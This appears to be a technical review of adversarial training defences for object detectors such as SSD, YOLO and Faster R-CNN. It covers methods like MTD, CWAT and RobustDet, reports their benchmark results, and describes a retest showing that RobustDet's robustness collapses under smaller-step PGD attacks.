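The difference in gradient size matters because PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient. If the label gradient is ten times as large as the box gradient at most pixels, the sum nearly always has the sign of the label gradient, so an attack on both losses is almost a pure classification attack.

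Zhang and Wang also ran each attack on one photograph from many random starting points and plotted the altered images in two dimensions. The images from the label attacks and the box attacks formed two clusters that only partly overlapped.

### The MTD algorithm

Their method, MTD (for "multi-task domain"), never blends the two gradients. It minimises

$$\max_{\bar{x} \,\in\, \mathcal{S}_{\text{cls}} \cup \mathcal{S}_{\text{loc}}} L(f_\theta(\bar{x}), \{y_k, b_k\}),$$

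where $\mathcal{S}_{\text{cls}}$ holds the allowed images that maximise the classification loss, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{loc}}$ those that maximise the localisation loss, and $L$ is the total loss over all true labels $y_k$ and boxes $b_k$. For each training image the program does the following:

1. Add random noise within the budget.
2. From that starting point, move every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the classification loss, and pull back any pixel that leaves the allowed range.
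3. From the same starting point, do the same for the localisation loss.
4. Compute the total loss on both altered images and keep the image with the higher value.
5. Update the detector on the kept image.

The invented numbers below show the choice for a photograph of a dog.

| Image (all values invented) | Label loss | Box loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| After the classification attack | 3.9 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
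| After the localisation attack | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.3 |

MTD trains on the classification attack here, because 5.0 exceeds 4.3. If the totals for the next photograph were 3.1 and 3.7, it would train on the localisation attack. Over many batches the detector sees both kinds, each at close to full strength on its own task. The method needs little computation because each attack takes a single step. Besides the update itself, it requires two attack gradients and two forward passes to compare the totals. The unaltered photographs never enter the training loss.

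MTD considers only two kinds of image, all of which are also available to an attack on the summed loss. With a perfect search, that attack would therefore find a total loss at least as high as MTD's. Any advantage of MTD must arise because a few gradient steps search imperfectly.

### Results on VOC and COCO

Zhang and Wang trained an SSD detector with a VGG-16 backbone on PASCAL VOC in five ways, from random starting weights and with a budget of 8/255. They then attacked each version with the same budget, using the classification and localisation attacks and two published ones. DAG (dense adversary generation) assigns a wrong label to each object and changes the image until the detector outputs that label. RAP (robust adversarial perturbation) combines a label loss and a box loss, and was designed to attack region proposal networks.

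| Training attack | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Combined loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Classification only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

MTD lowers clean accuracy by 24.1 points, a third of the original score, but raises accuracy by 27.6 points under the classification attack and 31.9 under the localisation attack. It scores 7.3 points higher under the classification attack than the detector trained on classification attacks alone, and about the same elsewhere. Training on localisation attacks preserves the most clean accuracy but is by far the weakest defence against DAG.

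Two results in the table are hard to explain. The detector trained on the combined loss lost the most clean accuracy. If that loss merely produced weak attacks, the detector should have had poor robustness but good clean accuracy, as is usual after training on weak attacks. Zhang and Wang attribute the detector's results to interference between the tasks, but they do not show how this would hurt accuracy on clean images. Each single-loss detector also beat the other under the attack that the other had trained on. Under a label attack, the detector trained on box attacks scored 23.7 and the one trained on label attacks scored 21.8.

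RAP is a weak test of the defence. Under RAP, MTD scores only 3.1 points below its clean score, and even the worst defended detector scores 40.8. RAP may be so much milder than plain PGD because SSD has no region proposal network for it to exploit.

This matters for MS-COCO, where 20-step RAP was the only attack reported. The standard SSD scored 39.8 on clean images and 2.8 under attack. With MTD training, it scored 27.8 and 16.5. The clean score fell by 12 points, or 30%, about the same proportion as on VOC. Five other combinations of detector and backbone, including YOLOv3, scored between 18.0 and 24.7 on clean images after MTD training and lost only 1.6 to 3.1 points under RAP. Zhang and Wang gave no undefended scores for those five, so the effect of MTD on their clean scores is unknown.

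On VOC, the gains varied little between detectors. Across four SSD-style and YOLO designs and three backbones, MTD scored between 22.9 and 29.4 under DAG, while undefended versions scored at most 0.5. The remaining failures included photographs with small objects and objects that look like another class, which undefended detectors of this kind also struggle with.

### Class imbalance and CWAT

In a crowded image, the attack can affect objects unevenly even if the label and box gradients agree. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, found that PGD on the total loss often fools a detector about some objects in a scene and leaves others correctly detected. They attributed this to dominance by a single object whose loss grows very large, and by a class with many more objects than the rest.

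To keep a single object from dominating the attack, Chen and colleagues clip each object's label loss and box loss at 6 while computing it. A label loss of 6 means that the detector gives the true class a probability of about 0.25%, so the attack on that object has already succeeded. Above the limit, the clipped loss has zero gradient, so further steps of the attack go towards the other objects. The idea comes from research on universal perturbations, where one fixed pattern must fool a classifier on many images, much as one perturbation here must affect several objects in a photograph.

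For the crowded class, they average the loss within each class before adding the classes together:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\big(\hat{l}_j^{\,\text{label}} + \hat{l}_j^{\,\text{box}}\big).$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes in the image, $n_c$ is the count for class $c$, and the hats mark clipped losses. They used the name class-wise adversarial training (CWAT) for training on attacks against this loss.

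If an image contains nine people and one dog, each with an invented loss of 2, the plain sum is 20, and the people contribute 18 of it, or 90%. The class-wise loss averages within each class, giving 2 for people and 2 for dogs, so each class contributes half.

If brightening one pixel raises each person's loss by 0.1 and lowers the dog's by 0.5, the summed effect is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so an ordinary attack brightens the pixel and makes the dog easier to detect. The class-wise effect, before dividing by two, is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so a class-wise attack darkens the pixel and makes the dog harder to detect. SSD's usual loss also averages over all matched boxes in the image, but dividing every term by the same number doesn't change the gradient's sign, which is all PGD uses.

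Chen and colleagues describe $n_c$ as the number of objects in a class, but in their formula it is the number of matched default boxes, SSD's name for anchors that overlap a real object. A large object can match many boxes. If one person near the camera matches 12 and eight people in the distance match one each, the near person accounts for 12 of the 20 terms (60%) in the loss for people. CWAT therefore balances the loss across classes but not across objects within a class. It uses this balancing only to generate the attack and still trains the detector's weights on the ordinary loss.

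CWAT saves computation by training on each batch four times in a row and carrying the perturbation over from one pass to the next, so the attack grows stronger while the detector learns. According to the *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021), CWAT needs 2 backward passes per update, compared with 23 for MTD, and trained 3.19 times faster. The figure of 23 assumes a ten-step MTD, but Zhang and Wang's published algorithm takes one step per task and would need about five passes by the same count.

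Chen and colleagues tested SSD on both datasets with a budget of 8/255 and ten-step attacks. They started from an ordinarily trained SSD. Zhang and Wang had released no code, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own MTD and kept the settings whose results came closest to the published ones. The table shows a version of MTD with the same fast training as CWAT. The object-wise method clips each object's losses but does not balance classes. The class-wise attack is PGD on the loss above.

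| Dataset | Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Standard | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| VOC | MTD | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 18.2 |
| VOC | Object-wise | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 20.3 |
| VOC | CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 |
| COCO | Standard | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| COCO | MTD | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| COCO | Object-wise | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
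| COCO | CWAT | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 |

On VOC, CWAT's main gain over MTD is 4.7 points of clean accuracy. Under the classification attack it leads MTD by 0.3 points, and the simpler object-wise method scores slightly higher than CWAT in every column. On COCO, CWAT beats both methods under all three attacks, by 1.2 to 4.2 points. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by noting that most VOC photographs contain few classes, which leaves little to balance. The results fit this explanation, but the margins over MTD are small, and the table gives single scores without any measure of spread across repeated runs.

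The class-wise attack may be the work's more useful contribution. It lowered every detector's score further than the classification attack did. On VOC, for example, MTD scored 22.1 under the classification attack and 18.2 under the class-wise attack, so the unbalanced classification attack had made MTD look about four points more robust than it was.

Chen and colleagues say that CWAT improves robustness "evenly" across classes, but their per-class scores support this only weakly. When they attacked the CWAT detector on VOC with images made by MTD's procedure, AP ranged from 8.9 for cows to 41.1 for cars. The object-wise detector scored 5.4 on cows and 40.9 on cars. Compared with that detector, CWAT raised AP for some of the weakest classes, such as dogs (from 8.0 to 11.6), but lowered it for trains (from 31.5 to 25.1).

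### Objectness in YOLO

MTD and CWAT attack two losses because SSD has two. The YOLO detectors of that period also score each candidate box for objectness. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) attacked each of YOLOv4's three losses separately. They used eight traffic-related classes from COCO and the KITTI set of 7,481 labelled road photographs with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the undefended detector scored as follows.

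| Attacked loss | KITTI | COCO traffic classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 80.1 | 66.1 |
| Classification | 70.5 | 62.5 |
| Localisation | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| Objectness | 24.3 | 19.0 |
| All three added | 24.6 | 19.2 |

Attacks on the classification or box loss barely hurt YOLOv4, though a classification attack of the same size cut the mAP of Zhang and Wang's SSD to 1.5. This is probably because the classification loss covers different errors in the two detectors. SSD has no objectness score and treats background as one of its classes, so raising its classification loss can make it miss objects or detect ones that aren't there. YOLOv4's classification loss covers only boxes that contain a real object, and it penalises only a wrong class. Its misses and false detections depend on the objectness loss, and Choi and Tian saw many false detections when they attacked that loss.

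Their abstract describes the objectness attack as 45.17% more effective on KITTI, but this figure is the difference in mAP points between it and the localisation attack. The objectness attack lowers mAP by only 0.35 points more than an attack on all three losses together.

Choi and Tian's defence extends MTD by choosing among three attacked images instead of two. It makes a one-step attack on each loss with a budget of 4/255, keeps the image with the highest total loss, and trains on both that image and the original. They also trained detectors on one type of attack at a time, on attacks against the sum of all three losses, and with MTD. The scores below were measured under a ten-step objectness attack with a budget of 4/255.

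| Training attack | KITTI | COCO traffic classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Classification | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Localisation | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| MTD | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| All three added | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Objectness | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Strongest of three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

On KITTI, training on the plain objectness attack gives the best defence, 7 points ahead of the three-way choice. On the COCO classes, the three-way choice is best by 0.2 points, and all methods are within about 3 points of each other. Choi and Tian suggest that the label and box gradients conflict more on KITTI, so that training on either hurts robustness to the other. They support this with a two-dimensional map of attacks on one KITTI image, in which the objectness attacks overlap both other groups. Such maps distort distances, and Choi and Tian did not measure the conflict across either dataset.

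Choi and Tian tested the defended detectors against only two attacks, one on objectness and one on the total loss, which are nearly the same attack for YOLOv4. A detector trained on objectness attacks was therefore tested on essentially what it had seen in training, and they did not check whether it had become easier to fool about labels or boxes. They also gave no clean scores for the retrained detectors, so their tables don't show how much clean accuracy was lost in exchange for robustness.

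### Is an attack on the sum really weak?

MTD is based on the claim that attacking the summed loss during training produces a poor defence. All three teams tested some version of this claim. Chen and colleagues did so with a detector trained on the combined loss without clipping.

| Study | Detector and data | Test attack | Combined loss: clean / attacked | MTD: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
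| Zhang and Wang | SSD, VOC | Classification, 8/255 | 38.7 / 18.3 | 48.0 / 29.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | SSD, VOC | Classification, 8/255 | 46.9 / 17.3 | 46.6 / 22.1 |
| Choi and Tian | YOLOv4, KITTI | Objectness, 4/255 | not given / 39.7 | not given / 36.1 |
| Choi and Tian | YOLOv4, COCO traffic | Objectness, 4/255 | not given / 34.6 | not given / 33.3 |

MTD's lead under attack is 10.8 points in Zhang and Wang's test but only 4.8 in Chen and colleagues' test of the same detector type, where the difference in clean accuracy also disappears. With clipping at 6, the combined loss reaches 21.8 under the classification attack, almost level with MTD, but its clean accuracy drops to 43.0. On YOLOv4, MTD falls behind, probably because Zhang and Wang's definition of it does not include objectness.

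All four rows fit a narrower claim, that the largest loss term largely determines the direction of a summed attack. The attack works well if that term governs the detector's worst failures, as objectness does in YOLOv4. If the term is instead an extremely large loss on one object, much of the attack is wasted on that object, and either clipping or MTD's separation fixes most of the problem.

The choice of clipping limit needs some caution because Chen and colleagues compared limits from 2 to 8 on the same VOC test images that supply their final results. Raising the limit from 2 to 8 lowered the clean score from 53.5 to 34.3 and raised the score under the classification attack from 19.1 to 20.4. This 19-point drop in clean accuracy is larger than most differences between the published methods.

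Their results also do not reproduce the odd pattern in Zhang and Wang's table, where each single-loss detector resisted the other loss's attack better. In their own table, the detector trained on classification attacks scores higher than the one trained on localisation attacks under both attacks, 23.6 to 14.6 and 33.4 to 27.9. Zhang and Wang's pattern was probably an accident of the training runs or the attack settings.

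Attacks with the same name can differ greatly in strength. DAG reduced the score of Zhang and Wang's undefended SSD to 0.3, but Chen and colleagues' version of DAG reduced theirs only to 29.1. Chen and colleagues' MTD detector scored 48.6 under that version and 46.6 on clean images, so the attack did not lower its score.

Each team chose the attacks used to test its own defence, and nearly all were PGD or FGSM on the losses used in training, with l-infinity budgets of at most 10/255. High scores in these tables are therefore good evidence of resistance to that family of attacks, but weak evidence of resistance to patches, other norms, or an attacker who builds a new loss to get around the defence. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) ranks both MTD and CWAT below RobustDet, a later design that changes the network as well as the training.

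### Training losses since 2025

Recent methods keep the min-max structure and adjust the loss or the region that the attack may change. Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, combine the ideas above in an attack that covers the label, box and confidence losses and a class-aware term that balances the categories. They tested the method on VOC and DIOR, a set of aerial and satellite photographs, and report large gains under PGD.

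In *Can't Slow Me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained against latency attacks, which slow a detector down with phantom objects. Published latency attacks have their own loss functions, but Wang and colleagues found that the ordinary objectness loss could replace them. Images altered to raise the objectness loss produced detector outputs with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to those from a latency attack (1 would mean the same direction), compared with between 0 and 0.2 for the classification loss.

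They also found that phantom objects appear on empty background before real objects, because background needs smaller changes. Their training attack therefore masks the objects and perturbs only the background. The mask starts at the size of each object's box. If the attacked detector still outputs more candidate boxes than the target GPU can process in time, the program shrinks the mask and trains again. In a separate test on VOC, clean accuracy rose steadily with mask size, while robust accuracy peaked when the mask covered about 90% of the object.

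For YOLOv5 on VOC, the results under a latency attack named Overload were:

| Training | Clean | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3 | 4.5 |
| MTD | 57.7 | 49.4 |
| Choi and Tian's method | 55.9 | 49.2 |
| Background only | 68.9 | 53.3 |

The background method loses 4.4 points of clean accuracy, against 15.6 for MTD and 17.4 for Choi and Tian's method, a comparison that fills a gap left by the 2022 experiments. On COCO its lead over MTD shrinks to 3.1 points on clean images and 0.2 under Overload. All three attacks in the comparison were latency attacks, which the method was built to resist, and the training budget was only 1/255. The loss of clean accuracy may be larger at the 8/255 used in earlier work on VOC. Because training leaves the objects unperturbed, there is also no reason to expect robustness when an attacker alters the objects themselves.

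*KDAT* (Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) adds knowledge distillation to adversarial training, so the detector learns partly by imitating another model's outputs. On COCO and the pedestrian dataset INRIA, it reports gains for Faster R-CNN and DETR of 10 to 15 points on attacked images and 2 to 4 points on clean ones. Adversarial training does not usually improve results on clean images. *KDAT*'s evaluation includes printed patches, which change only a small part of the image, so its clean result is not directly comparable with those of MTD or CWAT.

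All of these methods assume that raising a training loss produces the errors that matter. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines this assumption for the classification loss. The paper is about removing backdoors, hidden responses that an attacker plants in a model through its training, but its argument applies to any detector that scores each class independently. Suppose such a detector gives a dog a "dog" score of 0.9 and every other class a score near 0. Raising the classification loss lowers the dog score and raises all the others. If the attacker wants the dog to disappear, raising the other scores is counterproductive, because a "cat" score above the detection threshold leaves a box on the animal. If the attacker wants the dog labelled as a cat, raising the "horse" and "sheep" scores wastes part of the perturbation budget.

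The paper proves that the direction that raises the classification loss generally differs from the best direction for either aim. A detector that resists classification attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who tries to cause one specific error.

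## Separate filters for clean and attacked images, and a stronger retest

MTD and CWAT change which altered images a detector trains on, and both left SSD more than 20 points below its original clean accuracy on VOC. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) argued in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* that a better choice of training images would not recover those points, because clean and attacked images push the same weights in different directions. Their detector, RobustDet, uses different weights for the two kinds of image. They reported an AP50 of 75.4 on clean VOC photographs and 41.5 under a classification attack, both far above any earlier defence. Within a year, other researchers attacked the same trained detector with the same budget but smaller steps, and its AP50 under attack fell from 41.5 to 0.7.

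### Measuring the conflict

Dong and colleagues took an SSD detector already trained with MTD, trained it for a few more steps on one batch of images, and measured how the loss changed on a different batch. When both batches were clean, the loss fell for most images. When they trained on clean images and measured on attacked ones, the loss rose for most images. It also rose when they trained on attacked images and measured on clean ones, and this effect was larger. That fits the large drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes in detectors.

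They then looked for the cause in the gradients, layer by layer. Their measure, gradient entanglement, is

$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{clean}}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{g_{\text{clean}}^{\top}\, g_{\text{adv}}}{|g_{\text{adv}}|^2},$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$ are the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's weights, computed on clean and on attacked images. The ratio has a simple meaning for a small training step on attacked images. If the step lowers the loss on attacked images by 0.10, it lowers the loss on clean images by $\mathcal{R}$ times 0.10. With a ratio of 0.5 the clean loss falls by 0.05, with a ratio of 0 it stays the same, and with a ratio of −0.5 it rises by 0.05.

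In the adversarially trained SSD, the ratio was generally high, but negative in some of the first layers. Dong and colleagues took both as signs of interference. They reasoned that a trained detector has already learned the features that clean and attacked images share, so the remaining gradients should be nearly at right angles, with a ratio close to zero. But only the negative ratios indicate a conflict, because a high positive ratio means that a step on attacked images also helps clean ones. The loss changes are therefore better evidence of a conflict than the gradients, though they come from a single type of detector.

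Attacks appeared to harm classification more than localisation. A classification attack raised the defended detector's label loss much more than a localisation attack raised its box loss, and in the example pictures the boxes changed less than the labels. Dong and colleagues concluded that the conflict between clean and attacked images is worse for classification and that it spreads to the boxes, because the class scores determine which boxes the detector keeps. The two losses have different scales, so comparing their raw changes is weak evidence. In the later retest, an MTD-trained SSD had an AP50 of 38.1 under a localisation attack and 19.6 under a classification attack. These scores support the claim that boxes are harder to attack, but they don't show that the conflict with clean images is smaller for boxes.

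### How RobustDet works

An ordinary convolutional layer applies the same filters to every image. RobustDet stores several versions of each filter and mixes them afresh for each image. Before detection starts, a small separate network, the discriminator, takes in the whole image and outputs a list of weights $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_M$ that add up to 1. The layer then uses the filter

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i \, \theta_i.$$

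Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter has two stored versions whose values at one position are 0.8 and −0.2. For a clean photograph, the discriminator might output mixing weights of 0.95 and 0.05, which give a filter value of 0.75. For an attacked copy, it might output 0.05 and 0.95, which give −0.15. The detector can then process the two images quite differently using the same set of stored weights.

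The scheme fails if the discriminator gets the image wrong, and Dong and colleagues recognised that an attacker could target it. To make it harder to fool, they added a triplet loss, which compares three images at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aid}} = \sum \big[\, \text{JS}(D(x^a) \,\|\, D(x^p)) - \text{JS}(D(x^a) \,\|\, D(x^n)) + \gamma \,\big]_+.$$

Here $D(x)$ is the list of weights for image $x$. The images $x^a$ and $x^p$ are of the same kind (both clean or both attacked), and $x^n$ is of the other kind. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The loss is zero only when the weights for $x^a$ are further from those for $x^n$ than from those for $x^p$ by at least the margin $\gamma = 0.6$. With natural logarithms the divergence can't exceed 0.69, so this margin trains the discriminator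 to give clean and attacked images almost completely different mixtures.

A variant called RobustDet* adds a reconstruction loss. Partway through the backbone, the network predicts a mean and a spread for each feature. During training it draws features $z$ at random from that distribution, and a decoder $G$ tries to redraw the photograph from them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}} = \|G(z) - x\|^2.$$

The target $x$ is always the clean photograph, even when the input is an attacked copy. The features of an attacked dog must therefore contain enough information to reconstruct the clean image of the dog, which pulls them towards the clean image's features. A further penalty keeps the predicted distribution from collapsing to a single point. At test time, the detector uses the predicted means.

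### The original results

Dong and colleagues adversarially trained an ordinarily trained SSD, using a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. They tested it against the classification and localisation attacks, the class-wise attack from the CWAT work, and 150 steps of DAG. All scores are AP50.

| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-wise attack | DAG |
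|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Standard SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| VOC | RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 52.0 |
| VOC | RobustDet* | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 56.6 |
| COCO | Standard SSD | 42.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| COCO | RobustDet | 36.7 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| COCO | RobustDet* | 36.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

On VOC, RobustDet lost only 2.1 points of clean accuracy, and the reconstruction loss raised scores under attack by 3.9 to 5.6 points. On COCO, the reconstruction loss lowered every score, which Dong and colleagues attribute to a backbone too small to learn to reconstruct images from so many classes. Removing the triplet loss lowered the VOC score by 4.2 points under the classification attack but by only 0.5 points on clean images.

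The internal measurements improved too. Training RobustDet on either clean or attacked images changed its loss on the other kind by less than 0.1 on average, and the gradients for the two kinds were almost at right angles. On clean images, its boxes typically had a confidence of about 0.95, compared with about 0.7 for an MTD detector.

Some of Dong and colleagues' comparisons with earlier work were loose. They wrote that MTD loses nearly 30 points of clean accuracy, but that is the gap between their own SSD (77.5) and Zhang and Wang's MTD detector (48.0). Against Zhang and Wang's own undefended SSD, the loss is 24 points. The MTD row in Dong and colleagues' VOC comparison also combines scores from two different detectors, since its score under the class-wise attack matches the one Chen and colleagues published for their own reimplementation of MTD. These slips are too small to explain a lead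 of 12 points or more under the classification attack.

Dong and colleagues also tested RobustDet against attacks of 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and it remained robust at each setting. They did not vary the step size.

### The retest

Li and colleagues noticed that earlier work on defended detectors had used PGD with a step size equal to the whole budget. Careful evaluations of classifiers use smaller steps. Li and colleagues tested defended detectors with the same 20-step attack they had used on undefended ones. Its steps were a quarter of the budget, which they had found did more damage than steps of a tenth, a half or the whole budget.

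For RobustDet, which they call AARD after the title of the paper, they used the published code and trained weights, kept the budget at 8/255 and changed only the step size. They trained MTD and CWAT themselves, on both SSD and the more modern Faster R-CNN, starting from ordinarily trained detectors. They also included plain adversarial training, which attacks the sum of the detector's ordinary losses. These are the AP50 scores on VOC:

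| Detector | Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Standard | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| SSD | RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| SSD | MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| SSD | CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| SSD | Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
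| Faster R-CNN | MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | Plain adversarial training | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |

RobustDet scored slightly below the undefended SSD under all three attacks. The gaps are too small to show that the defence did harm, but it gave no protection. Its clean score of 75.4 is the score of the version without the reconstruction loss, and Li and colleagues gave no score for RobustDet*. Since RobustDet* relies on the same kind of discriminator, there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

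This small change to the attack had a large effect. With a step of 8 and a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at its original value moves to the edge of the allowed range on the first step. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step returns the pixel to its original value. The pixel can therefore only be at −8, 0 or +8, and the attack jumps between coarse, noisy versions of the image. With a step of 2, there are nine possible values, so the attack can make finer adjustments. Li and colleagues found that the discriminator detected only large perturbations and that several small updates easily evaded it. It had probably learned to detect the coarse noise, since the attacked images in its training came from the same family of attacks.

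RobustDet has almost no protection against an attacked image that its discriminator classifies as clean. Its high clean accuracy comes from filters that specialise in clean images, and those filters are presumably about as fragile as an ordinary detector's. All of the protection comes from the other filters, and the attacker can influence which ones the detector uses. The gradient of the detection loss also passes through the discriminator, so an attack that only tries to raise the loss can do so by shifting the mixture towards the clean filters.

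A network that sends clean and attacked images to different weights should have nearly perpendicular gradients for the two whether or not an attacker can fool the switch, so these gradients aren't evidence that the switch is robust. Dong and colleagues did separate the two learning tasks, but this replaced the conflict they had measured between clean and attacked images with a harder problem, because the discriminator has to tell the two apart while an attacker tries to fool it.

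In the retest, plain adversarial training, MTD and CWAT each still keep about 20 points under the classification attack on SSD and lose roughly 21 points on clean images. The advantage of the special training losses disappeared, however. MTD beat training on the combined loss by 10.8 points in Zhang and Wang's experiments and by 4.8 in Chen and colleagues', but here it is 1.1 points behind on SSD and 0.8 behind on Faster R-CNN. CWAT leads plain adversarial training by 0.3 and 0.1 points. These are single scores, and differences this small could easily come from variation between training runs.

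Li and colleagues' formula for MTD takes the larger of the label loss and the box loss for each object and attacks the sum, whereas Zhang and Wang made two altered images and kept the one with the higher total loss. If the code follows the formula, the MTD rows report results for a close variant of the original method. A different version could do somewhat better, but Chen and colleagues' version, which followed the original more closely, had already fallen to 22.1 under a ten-step attack.

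Li and colleagues wrote that earlier work on robust detectors had given "a false sense of security". The description fits RobustDet but is too harsh for CWAT, whose published score of 22.4 under the classification attack fell only to 21.0 under a stronger one.

### What a sound test needs

Dong and colleagues' attack cut the standard SSD to 1.8, and Li and colleagues' attack cut their standard SSD to 1.3. But RobustDet scored 41.5 under the first attack and 0.7 under the second. Defeating an undefended detector is easy, so it is very little evidence that an attack is strong enough to test a defence.

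The most obvious requirement is to use small steps, try several step sizes and report the most damaging one. It also helps to check that longer attacks do more damage than shorter ones. Cheng and colleagues, whose successor to RobustDet appears below, found that RobustDet does badly against PGD with only two or three steps. Dong and colleagues had tested 1 and 5 steps. Any altered image that a three-step attack can reach is also within the budget of a 20-step attack, so if the short attack does more damage, the long one is missing more damaging images and the score it gives is too high.

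Testers also need attacks based on several losses. In the retest, an SSD with plain adversarial training scored 37.7 under the localisation attack but 20.7 under the classification attack, so reporting only the localisation result would make it look almost twice as robust. The strongest attack also varies by detector. The class-wise attack was slightly stronger than the classification attack on this SSD but 2.8 points weaker on Faster R-CNN. Tests of YOLO-style detectors should include an attack on the objectness loss, which caused nearly all the damage in Choi and Tian's experiments.

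The attack should use the full gradient, through every component that affects the output, including any discriminator or filter-mixing step. Li and colleagues treat this as what makes an attack adaptive. It was enough to break RobustDet without any term aimed at the discriminator, but testing some other defences requires a term aimed at the defence itself. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* tests a defence that runs an object detector and a segmentation model side by side and raises an alarm when their outputs disagree. On clean images the agreement score was 0.91. An attack on both models at once destroyed their accuracy but left the agreement at 0.34, which is easy to detect. The researchers then added a term to the attack that rewards agreement between the two models. The score rose to 0.52, while the object detector's mAP still fell from 29.8 to 1.2. They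 reported that the defence still caught most of these images, and the result is more convincing because they had tried to evade it.

Finally, testers have to compute the attack on the defended model itself, because images altered to fool another model can make it look more robust than it is. The same paper shows this with two undefended versions of Faster R-CNN. Images altered to fool the version with a ResNet-50 backbone cut that version's mAP from 30.2 to 0.18, but they cut the mAP of the version with a Swin-T transformer backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0. Attacking the Swin-T version directly cut its mAP to 1.5.

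An evaluation that follows these rules can still miss a stronger attack. Li and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, because it is very slow on detectors and some of its attacks work only for classification. The scores of around 20 for MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training may therefore fall further under a stronger attack, though probably not to zero, since these detectors have no switch for an attack to fool.

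A retest also depends on researchers publishing their code and trained weights. Li and colleagues studied attacks on panoptic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel in an image to an object or a background region. An earlier benchmark by Daza and colleagues used an attack that cut an undefended model's quality score to 12.3. Li and colleagues' attack cut the same type of model's score to 1.5, so the benchmark's figures for defended models are probably too high as well. Li and colleagues couldn't check this because nobody had released the defended model.

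### Successors to RobustDet

Several later defences also choose filters for each image. The closest is AIAD (Adversarial Intensity Aware Robust Detector), by Cheng and colleagues (2025), which the survey *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) describes. Cheng and colleagues found that RobustDet fails against short attacks, so they trained a discriminator to sort images into clean, weakly attacked and strongly attacked, and adjust the filters to match. On COCO they reported higher scores than MTD, CWAT and RobustDet on clean images and under FGSM, PGD and class-wise attacks.

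Adding a category for weak attacks is a sensible fix for that particular gap, but the filters still depend on how the discriminator classifies an image that the attacker controls. An attacker can now look for images that the discriminator puts in any of the wrong categories. The survey gives no step size for AIAD's tests and mentions no attack that targets the new discriminator. Until someone tests AIAD with small-step attacks that use full gradients, its lead over RobustDet is weak evidence of robustness, because RobustDet's own published scores were wrong by about 40 points.

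The survey also covers two methods that train the filter mixing with contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images of the same kind and pushes apart those of clean and attacked images. One of them, RCP, adds a module that filters out adversarial noise, and needs a separate copy of its modules for each type of attack. RCP is reportedly more robust than RobustDet on VOC, with only a marginal loss of clean accuracy. RobustDet's original results also combined higher robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, so RCP's results need the same kind of retest before anyone relies on them. The survey repeats RobustDet's claims, and its discussion of adversarial training cites Li and colleagues only for their findings on backbones.

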